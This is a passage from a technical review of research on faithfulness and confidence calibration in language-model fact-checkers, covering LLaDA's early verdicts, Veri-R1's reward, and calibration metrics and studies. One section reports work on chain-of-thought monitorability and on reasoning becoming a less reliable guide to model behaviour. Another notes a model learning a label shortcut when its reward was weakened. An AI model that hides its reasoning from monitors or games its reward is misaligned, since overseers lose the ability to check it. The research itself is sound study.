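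A rationale can be faithful even if a probe detects the answer before the model writes the rationale, because the probe shows when the answer becomes available but doesn't identify what it was based on. A model that already associates Messi with football, and then writes that Messi is a footballer, may be giving the real grounds for its answer.

A model's rationale can also be wrong even when its internal state contains the correct label. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models so that a classifier could read the correct label from their internal state while they wrote the rationale. One model labeled a sorting program's running time correctly, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list. This mismatch isn't surprising, because the training data had paired programs with the wrong explanations.

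### Early verdicts in a diffusion model

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026), the most direct study of these questions on real claims, tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. The model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning where its confidence is highest rather than working from left to right. It chooses each word based on all the words already in place, on both sides of the blank. It can therefore fill in the verdict before the reasoning, even when the verdict comes last in the text.

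Devasier used the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set with the annotators' evidence, and allowed only "supported" and "refuted" as verdicts. The results imply that about 71% of the scored claims were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would score about 71%. The set has 305 refuted claims, which would put the number scored at roughly 430, so Devasier probably left out the claims with the other two labels.

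Devasier first compared LLaDA with two ordinary models, asking for the verdict and the justification in both orders:

| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the justification first made little difference, though each figure comes from a single run. The comparison barely tests the effect of order for Qwen, because it had already reasoned at length before writing either part. Llama's scores are also weak evidence about order, because they are close to what it would get by always answering "refuted". LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps whichever order the prompt requested, and filled in the justification afterwards.

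Devasier then kept the verdict blank until LLaDA had written a certain share of its text:

| Share of the text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The delay did no harm at first because the first quarter of the text is mostly formatting. At 90%, LLaDA did hardly better than giving the same answer every time. Its early prediction had often been right but changed as the justification grew. A related test included the claim that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. LLaDA wrote that the correct date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates. An error like this can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

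Later text can still change a verdict that LLaDA predicts early on, because the model recalculates its prediction after every new word while the verdict is blank. Suppose it gives "supported" a probability of 0.8 at the start. Normally, it fills in "supported" immediately, and the justification it writes afterwards can't change the verdict. If the researcher keeps the blank open, an invented date in the justification can lower the probability to 0.4, and the verdict becomes "refuted".

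In one of two further experiments on this influence, Devasier filled in the wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification around it. Another language model judged that 44% of the justifications contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the correct one. The other 56%, which Devasier counts as rationalising the wrong verdict, contained logical errors (37% of all justifications), invented facts (13%) or other faults (6%).

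Devasier next gave LLaDA these corrupted justifications and had it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when LLaDA received justifications written by AVeriTeC's annotators. Devasier concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the quality of the justification.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. To avoid giving away the answer, Devasier hid words such as "true", "supported" and "refuted" in the corrupted justifications. This left revealing words like "hoax" in justifications that argued against a claim, but removed most of the clues from those that argued for one. LLaDA then answered "refuted" for 73% of the refuted claims and 83% of the supported ones, so it strongly favoured that label regardless of the claim. Some of the drop to 57.3% may therefore come from the hidden words. Hiding the same words in LLaDA's normal justifications would show how much.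 The annotators wrote their justifications to explain the official verdict, so a high score with them is expected.

Delaying the verdict may not hurt ordinary models, which write from left to right, as it hurt LLaDA. They can't use a justification that comes after the verdict, and when the reasoning comes first, they have been trained to answer at the end of it. LLaDA had to justify a verdict it hadn't yet filled in, which it normally avoids doing. It also had room for only about 48 tokens of justification, a sentence or two, and the evidence was already in the prompt. Claims that need several steps of reasoning might give a different result.

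Ordinary models do seem to commit to an answer early. Besides the results from Cox and colleagues, Young describes two studies from 2026. In one, reasoning models often settled on an answer early and kept writing. In the other, text beyond the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning had less and less effect on the answer.

### Scoring the label and the evidence together

A fact-checking system can also have to show which evidence it used. He and colleagues built this into the training of Veri-R1, which searches for evidence, reasons about it, and then gives a label and a list of the sentences it relied on. During training, each answer earned a reward:

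> reward = label score × validity weight + evidence score + format score

The label score is 2 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. For "supported" and "refuted", the validity weight is 1 if the model cited all of the annotators' evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 if it cited less. The evidence score is the Jaccard overlap between the sentences the model cited and those the annotators chose. Following the required format earns 1 point.

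Suppose the annotators chose three sentences and the model gives the right label. If it cites two of the three and one irrelevant sentence, it scores 2 × 0.5 for the label, 0.5 for the evidence and 1 for the format, a total of 2.5 out of 4. If it cites only one of the three, it scores 0 for the label, 0.33 for the evidence and 1 for the format, a total of 1.33. A lucky guess therefore scores much lower than a verdict with the right evidence. When He and colleagues removed the validity weight, the Qwen model's coverage of the evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut to the label.

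The table gives two figures for each model, the share of claims with the right label and the share with both the right label and exactly the right evidence:

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 3B, untrained | Qwen 2.5 3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 65% / 27% | 50% / 17% | 61% / 29% |
| EX-FEVER | 55% / 25% | 43% / 18% | 61% / 32% |
| FEVER | 74% / 41% | 63% / 19% | 70% / 49% |
| SciFact | 75% / 38% | 54% / 23% | 63% / 39% |
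| HoVer | 74% / 59% | 62% / 46% | 64% / 54% |

On FEVEROUS, GPT-4o cited the right evidence for fewer than half of the claims it labeled correctly. For some of the others, it may have cited good evidence that the annotators hadn't chosen, or one sentence too many.

A high score on the second figure is also easier to get on claims labelled "not enough information", because He and colleagues didn't require all the evidence for those claims. On SciFact, the trained model got both parts right for 90% of them, but for only 11% of supported claims and 15% of refuted ones. The improvement on FEVER is more convincing because it appears under all three labels. For supported claims, the share with both parts right rose from 5% to 46%.

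Citing the right sentences makes a verdict easier to check, but it doesn't prove that the model used them to reach the verdict. The model could have recalled the verdict from training and then found sentences to match. Altering a cited sentence, as in the Eiffel Tower example, would test whether the verdict depends on it.

### What an unfaithful rationale can still reveal

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young's results support this view. When models followed a misleading hint, their reasoning contained a hint-related keyword in 88% of cases, so a reader could have caught many of them. Similarly, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) accepts that monitoring a model's reasoning will miss some misbehavior, but recommends it alongside other safety methods.

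There is a fairly strong argument that a model's rationale is useful in fact-checking even if the model settled on "refuted" before writing it, because a reader can check the dates, figures and sources it contains. An invented date is a good reason to distrust the verdict, whether or not it caused the verdict. Finding no errors is a much weaker reason to trust the verdict, because a model that leans towards "false" can usually find true facts to cite.

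The written steps are probably most informative when the model can't reach the verdict without them, as with the logic problems that Cox and colleagues used. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they improve. For example, if one model has to write out a budget calculation, its successor may be able to do it before writing anything.

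## Obtaining and measuring confidence in a verdict

When a fact-checking system labels a claim "refuted" with 80% confidence, it can calculate that 80% in any of four ways. These methods often give different numbers for the same verdict, and some need access that commercial services don't always provide.

| Source of confidence | Calculation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Add up the probabilities of the label's spellings | Token probabilities, one query |
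| Verbalised confidence | Read the number that the model writes | Text only, one query |
| Agreement | Repeat the prompt and count how often the label comes back | Text only, several queries |
| Second question | Ask whether the verdict is correct and read the probability of "yes" | Token probabilities, two queries |

### The probability of the label

A label can have several spellings, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up their probabilities, including those of versions with a space in front. Dividing by the total for all the labels gives a confidence:

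> confidence in a label = Σ P(spellings of that label) / Σ P(spellings of all labels)

In the earlier example, the probabilities of the spellings of "true" added up to 0.40 and those of "false" to 0.35. Confidence in "true" is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or 53%.

Services that reveal token probabilities may show only the most likely ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for instance, requests the top 20. The calculation also assumes that the model's first word is the label. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that first-token probabilities are known to differ from the answers models go on to write. If a model tends to start with "The claim is", the label probabilities at that point reveal little about its conclusion.

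Long labels are also a problem. In the earlier example, "not enough information" got a probability of only 0.144. To avoid penalising long answers, some researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is the cube root of 0.144. But that gives 0.52 for a label that the model would write only 14% of the time.

Giving each label a letter avoids this problem. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest models at the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because the models chose it too rarely. "Not enough information" is a similar option, but the models described earlier often overused it.

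A label's probability also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' short answers to questions from four datasets and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of prompt determined whether token probability or verbalised confidence looked better calibrated. The effect is probably smaller for verdicts, because the prompt lists the labels and so gives the model less freedom in phrasing its answer.

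### After a chain of thought

If the model reasons before giving its verdict, the label's probability measures how certain the verdict is given that particular reasoning. Suppose the claim is again that a city's budget grew by 40%, when the evidence implies 36%. In seven runs out of ten, the model calculates 36% and then gives "refuted" a probability of 0.99. In the other three it makes a mistake, arrives at 40%, and gives "supported" a probability of 0.99. Every run looks almost certain, but the model's overall probability of answering "refuted" is only about 0.70:

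> P(verdict | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(verdict | prompt, reasoning)

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave the same wrong answer with and without reasoning (3 inches instead of 2), but it was more confident after reasoning. Across the tests, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among repeated answers remained effective, probably because each repetition includes new reasoning.

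### Asking the model for a number

Verbalised confidence needs only one more instruction:

> Label the claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. Then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your label is correct. Claim: Shakira is Canadian.

A model generates its stated confidence as it does any other text, and it may write 90 because people often do. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models of the time and found that most of the confidence numbers they gave were multiples of five between 80 and 100. All five models were overconfident, though GPT-4 was the least so. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also found that OpenAI's models consistently overstated their confidence on hard factual questions.

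A model may also state nearly the same confidence whatever the answer is. Kim and Kang supplied answers themselves and asked models only for the probability that each was correct. The stated probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

Making the model consider alternatives first can improve its calibration. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked GPT-4 to answer science questions with its four best guesses and a probability for each. Its average calibration error was 6 percentage points, compared with 20 when it gave a single guess.

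The system described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, which won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, does something similar with verdicts. The model rates how strongly it agrees with each of AVeriTeC's four labels, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the system picks the label with the highest rating. A formula called softmax turns the ratings into confidences:

> confidence in a label = e^(its rating) / Σ e^(rating of each label)

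If the model rates "refuted" 5, "conflicting evidence" 4 and the other two labels 1, the confidences are 71%, 26% and about 1% each. Unlike a single number, these show which label came second. But the conversion from ratings to percentages is arbitrary. Even the clearest possible ratings, one 5 and three 1s, give only 95%, however reliable such verdicts are. The team evaluated the system's verdicts and evidence, but not these confidences.

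### Counting repeated answers

The same prompt can produce different verdicts if the temperature is above zero. Confidence is then the share of repeated answers that match the verdict:

> agreement = (1/K) × Σ 1[answer k has the same label as the verdict]

Confidence in a label is the share of K repeated answers that give that label. If eight out of ten answers are "refuted", confidence in "refuted" is 80%. With K = 3, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

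Agreement among repeated answers overstates confidence when there are few labels. With two labels, the more common one always gets at least half the answers. If a model guesses at random ten times, that label's share will average 62%, which is 12 points higher than the 50% chance that the verdict is correct.

A larger problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to four-option, graduate-level science questions. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often, but its majority answers were slightly more accurate. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. A model that overuses one numbered verdict could seem confident for the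 same reason.

Repeating one prompt also can't reveal how much the verdict depends on its wording.

### Asking whether the verdict is correct

A second prompt can show the model its own verdict and ask about it:

> Claim: Shakira is Canadian. Proposed label: not enough information. Is the proposed label correct? (A) Yes (B) No

> confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method as P(True). They asked the model whether a proposed answer was "true" or "false". This wording could be confusing when the answer is itself a verdict. If the proposed label is "refuted", a model asked whether that is true may evaluate the claim instead of the label.

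Without examples in the prompt, the models gave most of their own answers a probability near 50%, and the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples improved calibration. On questions with short answers, showing the model several other answers it had given also helped, perhaps because the alternatives made a weak answer easier to spot.

When a service hides token probabilities, researchers have measured confidence in other ways. Tian and colleagues asked the second question repeatedly and counted the answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had the model write the probability as a number.

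Meyer and colleagues then reworded the second question while keeping the answers fixed. One version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The rewordings changed the confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. A system that sends verdicts below 80% to a human would send different ones depending on the wording.

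### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points too confident |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points too cautious |

Expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the verdicts:

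> expected calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 points.

The result depends on how researchers group the verdicts. If all 100 were in one group, the average confidence would be 81% and the accuracy 74%, so the error would be only 0.07, because overconfidence in one half of the table and underconfidence in the other would partly cancel out. Studies often use 10 or 15 groups, some with equal ranges of confidence and others with equal numbers of answers, so their figures aren't always comparable.

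The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared difference between the confidence in each verdict and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

For the verdicts in the table, the squared differences are:

- 48 right at 95%: 48 × 0.05² = 0.12
- 12 wrong at 95%: 12 × 0.95² = 10.83
- 26 right at 60%: 26 × 0.40² = 4.16
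- 14 wrong at 60%: 14 × 0.60² = 5.04

The squared errors add up to 20.15, so the Brier score is about 0.20. More than half comes from the 12 confident mistakes. A model gets its lowest expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right, so it can't gain by exaggerating or understating its confidence.

Errors in the official labels distort both measures. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence, but 10% of the official labels in a two-label test are wrong. It will match the official label only 86% of the time and look nine points overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer their program had marked wrong and found several were correct. Correcting those marks raised the two models' accuracy by four and three points and made their confidence look considerably better calibrated.

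### Calibrated but useless

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reader decide which verdicts to check. If the model in the example gave all 100 verdicts a confidence of 74%, its calibration error would be zero, because 74 of them are right. Its Brier score would also improve slightly, to 0.19. But a reader would have no reason to doubt one verdict more than another.

Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting answered 93.6% of school maths problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its stated confidence couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a program could label every claim in AVeriTeC's development set "refuted" with 61% confidence, without reading any of them, and have a calibration error of zero because 61% of the claims are refuted.

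Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks the verdicts, usually with AUROC (called AUC earlier). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 100-verdict example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has higher confidence in 672 pairs, lower in 312, and the same in 940, so AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924, or 0.59. This is only slightly better than the 0.5 that would result from giving every verdict the same confidence.

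Confidence scores can rank verdicts well without being well calibrated. If a model gave all its right verdicts 30% confidence and all its wrong ones 20%, its AUROC would be 1, even though the percentages would be far from its actual accuracy. Poor scaling is easier to fix than poor ranking, since recalibration can correct the scale but can't separate verdicts that all have the same confidence.

### How the sources compare

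Meyer and colleagues tested three of the sources on the same 99 trivia questions with two recent models. In their version of the second question, the model wrote its confidence as a number. They measured agreement using three further answers.

| Model | Source | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Verbalised | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.96 |
| | Second question | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.92 |
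| | Agreement | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verbalised | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.94 |
| | Second question | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.96 |
| | Agreement | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.79 |

Verbalised confidence did well on every measure, and agreement between answers was the worst at ranking. All three further answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. With so few errors, a few different answers could change the order of the confidence sources. No source was clearly best in Ding's comparison, which used GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions.

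The early studies also disagreed. Tian and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verbalised confidence was better calibrated on trivia than its "conditional probabilities", with an error of 2.4 points compared with 7.8. They estimated those probabilities from ten repeated answers, so they were effectively comparing verbalised confidence with agreement. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement did better with GPT-3.5. Agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for verbalised confidence. On school maths problems, the scores were 0.93 and 0.55.

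The kind of question may explain this. Arithmetic mistakes tend to vary between attempts, so repeating the question exposes them, but a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it. If so, agreement between answers should be a better measure of confidence for a claim about budget growth than for one based on a popular misconception. None of these studies tested this prediction on verdicts.

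### Combining certainty with consistency

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, a January 2026 paper by Haoran Wang and colleagues, does test confidence in verdicts. Their method combines two scores. Certainty is the difference between the summed probabilities of the "true" and "false" tokens:

> certainty = |P(true) − P(false)|

There is one exception. If the two likeliest tokens stand for the same verdict, certainty is 1.

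For consistency, the model writes several rationales under each assumption, true and false, as in the earlier example about the capital of Australia. A smaller model then estimates how likely each rationale from one set is to contradict each rationale from the other:

> consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

The researchers combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall. They tested the result on claims from SciFact and HoVer and on claims from FELMWk, a set of statements written by language models. The models had no evidence, and all the claims were true or false. These are the calibration errors in percentage points:

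| Claims and models | Verbalised | Certainty | Consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| SciFact, average of five models | 31.3 | 28.8 | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| FELMWk, average of five models | 28.5 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| HoVer, average of five models | 42.0 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 27.4 |

The combined score had a lower error than verbalised confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. It had the lowest error of all four scores in five cases, while consistency alone was lowest in nine, including SciFact with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and certainty in one. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the combined score was lowest in nearly every case. Averaged over all 15 cases, the error was 23.1 points for consistency and 23.0 for the combined score, so adding certainty made almost no difference.

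Small differences in these figures mean little. The SciFact sample had 187 claims, and the researchers used 15 groups by default, or about 12 claims per group. If the scores were spread evenly over the groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of roughly nine points by chance.

The large gap between verbalised confidence and consistency is more convincing, though part of it may be due only to lower scores. When a model is overconfident, almost any lower score reduces the calibration error, whether or not it identifies the doubtful verdicts. The rankings are better evidence for the method. The combined score had a higher AUROC than verbalised confidence except for GPT-4o on SciFact.

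The rule that sets certainty to 1 is hard to justify. Suppose the probabilities are "True" 0.35, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.22 and "false" 0.18. The two likeliest tokens both mean true, so certainty is 1, although their probabilities total only 0.60. If "False" had 0.26 and "false" 0.14, the totals for true and false would be the same, but "False" would be the second-likeliest token and certainty would be 0.20. With a consistency of 0.5, the combined score would drop from 0.67 to 0.29 because the model split its probability differently between two spellings of the same word.

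Without the exception, certainty is too low. Totals of 0.60 and 0.40 give a certainty of 0.20, but the verdict is right 60% of the time if the probabilities are accurate. The paper's appendix includes a different formula for the calibration tests, which would turn the first set of probabilities into a confidence of about 0.6. The rule may therefore not have affected the published errors.

Consistency also has weaknesses. If a model has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its rationales will agree and it will score high. A model that follows the instruction closely and argues each side as well as it can will score low, even if it would answer correctly when asked directly. The paper also describes an uncertain model's two hedged rationales as weakly consistent, but the formula gives them a high score because they do not contradict each other.

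The researchers also built a fact-checker that uses the two scores to decide how to search:

- If both are high, the model answers from memory.
- If only certainty is high, it searches for the point on which its rationales contradict each other most.
- If only consistency is high, it writes a query for the information it lacks.
- If both are low, it starts a longer search in several rounds.

With GPT-4o, this system had an F1 of 0.76 on false HoVer claims and 0.62 on false SciFact claims. FIRE, an earlier system that uses verbalised confidence to decide when to search, had 0.66 and 0.58. The different search methods could explain some of the gap, but the two scores also did better than verbalised confidence when both systems used FIRE's search. With GPT-4o mini, FIRE did slightly better on false SciFact claims, with an F1 of 0.57 compared with 0.55.

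### Verbalised confidence in 15 frontier models

To compare more recent models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. They kept the questions private so that the answers couldn't end up in training data. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds:

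- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a wrong option
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the Brier score the model would get if its confidence always equaled its average accuracy, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

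| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
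| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, although Gemini gave more correct answers, because Claude's confidence was more informative. The volunteer's confidence was even more informative and had the lowest calibration error.

The researchers compare the models with someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. But the guesser is right only a quarter of the time, so this comparison reflects both how much a model knows and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the guesser, yet its stated confidence was more useful than a constant number. The confidence stated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini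 3.1 Flash-Lite was no better than a constant number, or was worse.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also newer than several models that did much better, so a recent release does not guarantee good calibration. The companies have since replaced these models with newer ones.

The mix of questions probably made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can recognise from the wording alone that it can't know the color of a kiosk, and state 25% confidence. On the calculations, most models were accurate and well calibrated. The claims in a fact-checking dataset don't fall into such obvious groups, so the same models might be worse at giving their correct verdicts higher confidence than their wrong ones.

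The benchmark also has no verdict labels. Each question has one correct option, which the researchers confirmed by calculation or from a source. A model can be certain of every fact behind a political claim and still have good reason to be unsure whether a PolitiFact editor rated it "half true" or "mostly false".

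## What reasoning and recalibration do to confidence

Models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Letting a model reason first may help, and so may adjusting its stated confidence afterwards, using claims that people have already labelled. Nearly all the evidence on both methods comes from question answering, where a model recalls a name or solves a maths problem. Only one of the studies below measures confidence in verdict labels, and its figures have serious problems.

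### Three results on reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same 32-billion-parameter models. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two factual and four made up of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, they were prompted to give a solution, assess how sure they were, and then choose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a lower calibration error, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC.

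The number of separate comparisons is probably smaller, because two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical results on every dataset, and one row looks like a copying error. Leaving out either model still gives 27 of 30 comparisons.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can raise confidence beyond accuracy. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning, and a follow-up question asked for a confidence from 0 to 1. The average confidence in this table is the sum of the accuracy and the gap they report:

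| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 1.5 points |

The argument rests mainly on the last column, which can't be right. Calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, so the error without reasoning must have been at least 49 points.

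The other columns mostly contradict the paper's title. From no reasoning to the most reasoning, confidence rose by three points and accuracy by 28, so the gap between them halved. Only the step from brief to step-by-step reasoning fits the paper's argument. Accuracy fell by eight points at that step, but with 40 to 50 usable answers per prompt, that is a difference of about four answers. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and answers that hedged instead of giving a number were excluded.

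In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of reasoning training on calibration depends on the task. They asked models to reason step by step and give a confidence from 0% to 100%. On competition maths, Qwen 2.5 32B had a calibration error of 0.752, compared with 0.240 for a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning (R1-Distill) and 0.183 for a version with further reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1). On hard factual questions, R1-Distill did worse than the original model.

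### The same models on easier and harder questions

Yoon and colleagues tested these three models too, so the two studies can be compared directly on factual questions:

| Questions | Accuracy | Qwen 2.5 32B | R1-Distill | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (Yoon and colleagues) | 72–74% | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| NonambigQA (Yoon and colleagues) | 47–52% | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| FreshQA (Zeng and colleagues) | 35–36% | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
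| SimpleQA (Zeng and colleagues) | 5–7% | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |

Reasoning lowered the calibration error on the two easier sets and raised it, sometimes only slightly, on the two harder ones. Difficulty probably explains much of this. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill rarely stated less than 55% confidence. This causes little calibration error when the model is right 73% of the time, but a large error when it is right 7% of the time. On competition maths, reasoning raised accuracy from 10% to 66%, which alone closed much of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

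The studies also differ in their prompts and in which questions they count. Zeng and colleagues left out questions that a model declined to answer. Qwen 2.5 32B declined 2,492 of the factual questions and R1-Distill declined 76. On the questions that both models answered, Qwen's calibration error was 0.591 and R1-Distill's was 0.640, so the extra questions R1-Distill answered don't explain the whole difference. Scale may also matter, since DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than R1-Distill, was better calibrated on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, with an error of 0.324 against 0.515.

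A model's reluctance to state confidence below 55% should matter less with two labels than with six. If the only labels are "true" and "false", a model that gives "true" less than a 50% chance should answer "false", so its confidence in its answer never needs to fall below 50%. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, GPT-4o matched the official rating on 27% of claims when given no evidence. A model with that accuracy that never stated less than 55% confidence would be badly overconfident.

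The studies also measure the effect of length in different ways. Zeng and colleagues compared long and short reasoning on science questions and found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and confidence. Calibration error stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens, then rose somewhat for the smaller models. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how extra length affects a given answer.

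Yoon and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning off at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as the reasoning went on, while their accuracy changed little. The non-reasoning models' calibration did not improve and sometimes got worse. Adding the word "Wait" to make the reasoning models continue past their normal stopping point gave no reliable further gain.

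### How a coherent argument raises confidence

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of correctly recalling how a senator voted. It writes that she voted against the bill, then adds three sentences explaining why that vote fits her party, her state and her earlier speeches. If it would have given equally good reasons for the opposite vote, those sentences are no evidence that it recalled the vote correctly, and its chance of being right is still 60%.

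A reader might still count each sentence as independent evidence that doubles the odds. Three doublings would raise the odds from 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) to 12, a probability of 92%. But the sentences only make the argument more coherent; they don't test the original recollection.

Hiremath and Hiremath propose that something similar, which they call "hypothesis lock-in", happens inside a model. The model settles on an answer early, and because each word depends on the words before it, later sentences tend to agree with that answer. If the stated confidence reflects how consistent the text is, it will rise with every sentence. Their experiment is too weak to confirm this, and they acknowledge that real models sometimes revise an early answer.

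An experiment by Yoon and colleagues gives better support. They had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill's reasoning, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. R1-Distill then answered again from the edited text. On TriviaQA, its accuracy stayed at 73%, but its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing only the part where it assessed its own confidence raised the error to just 0.063.

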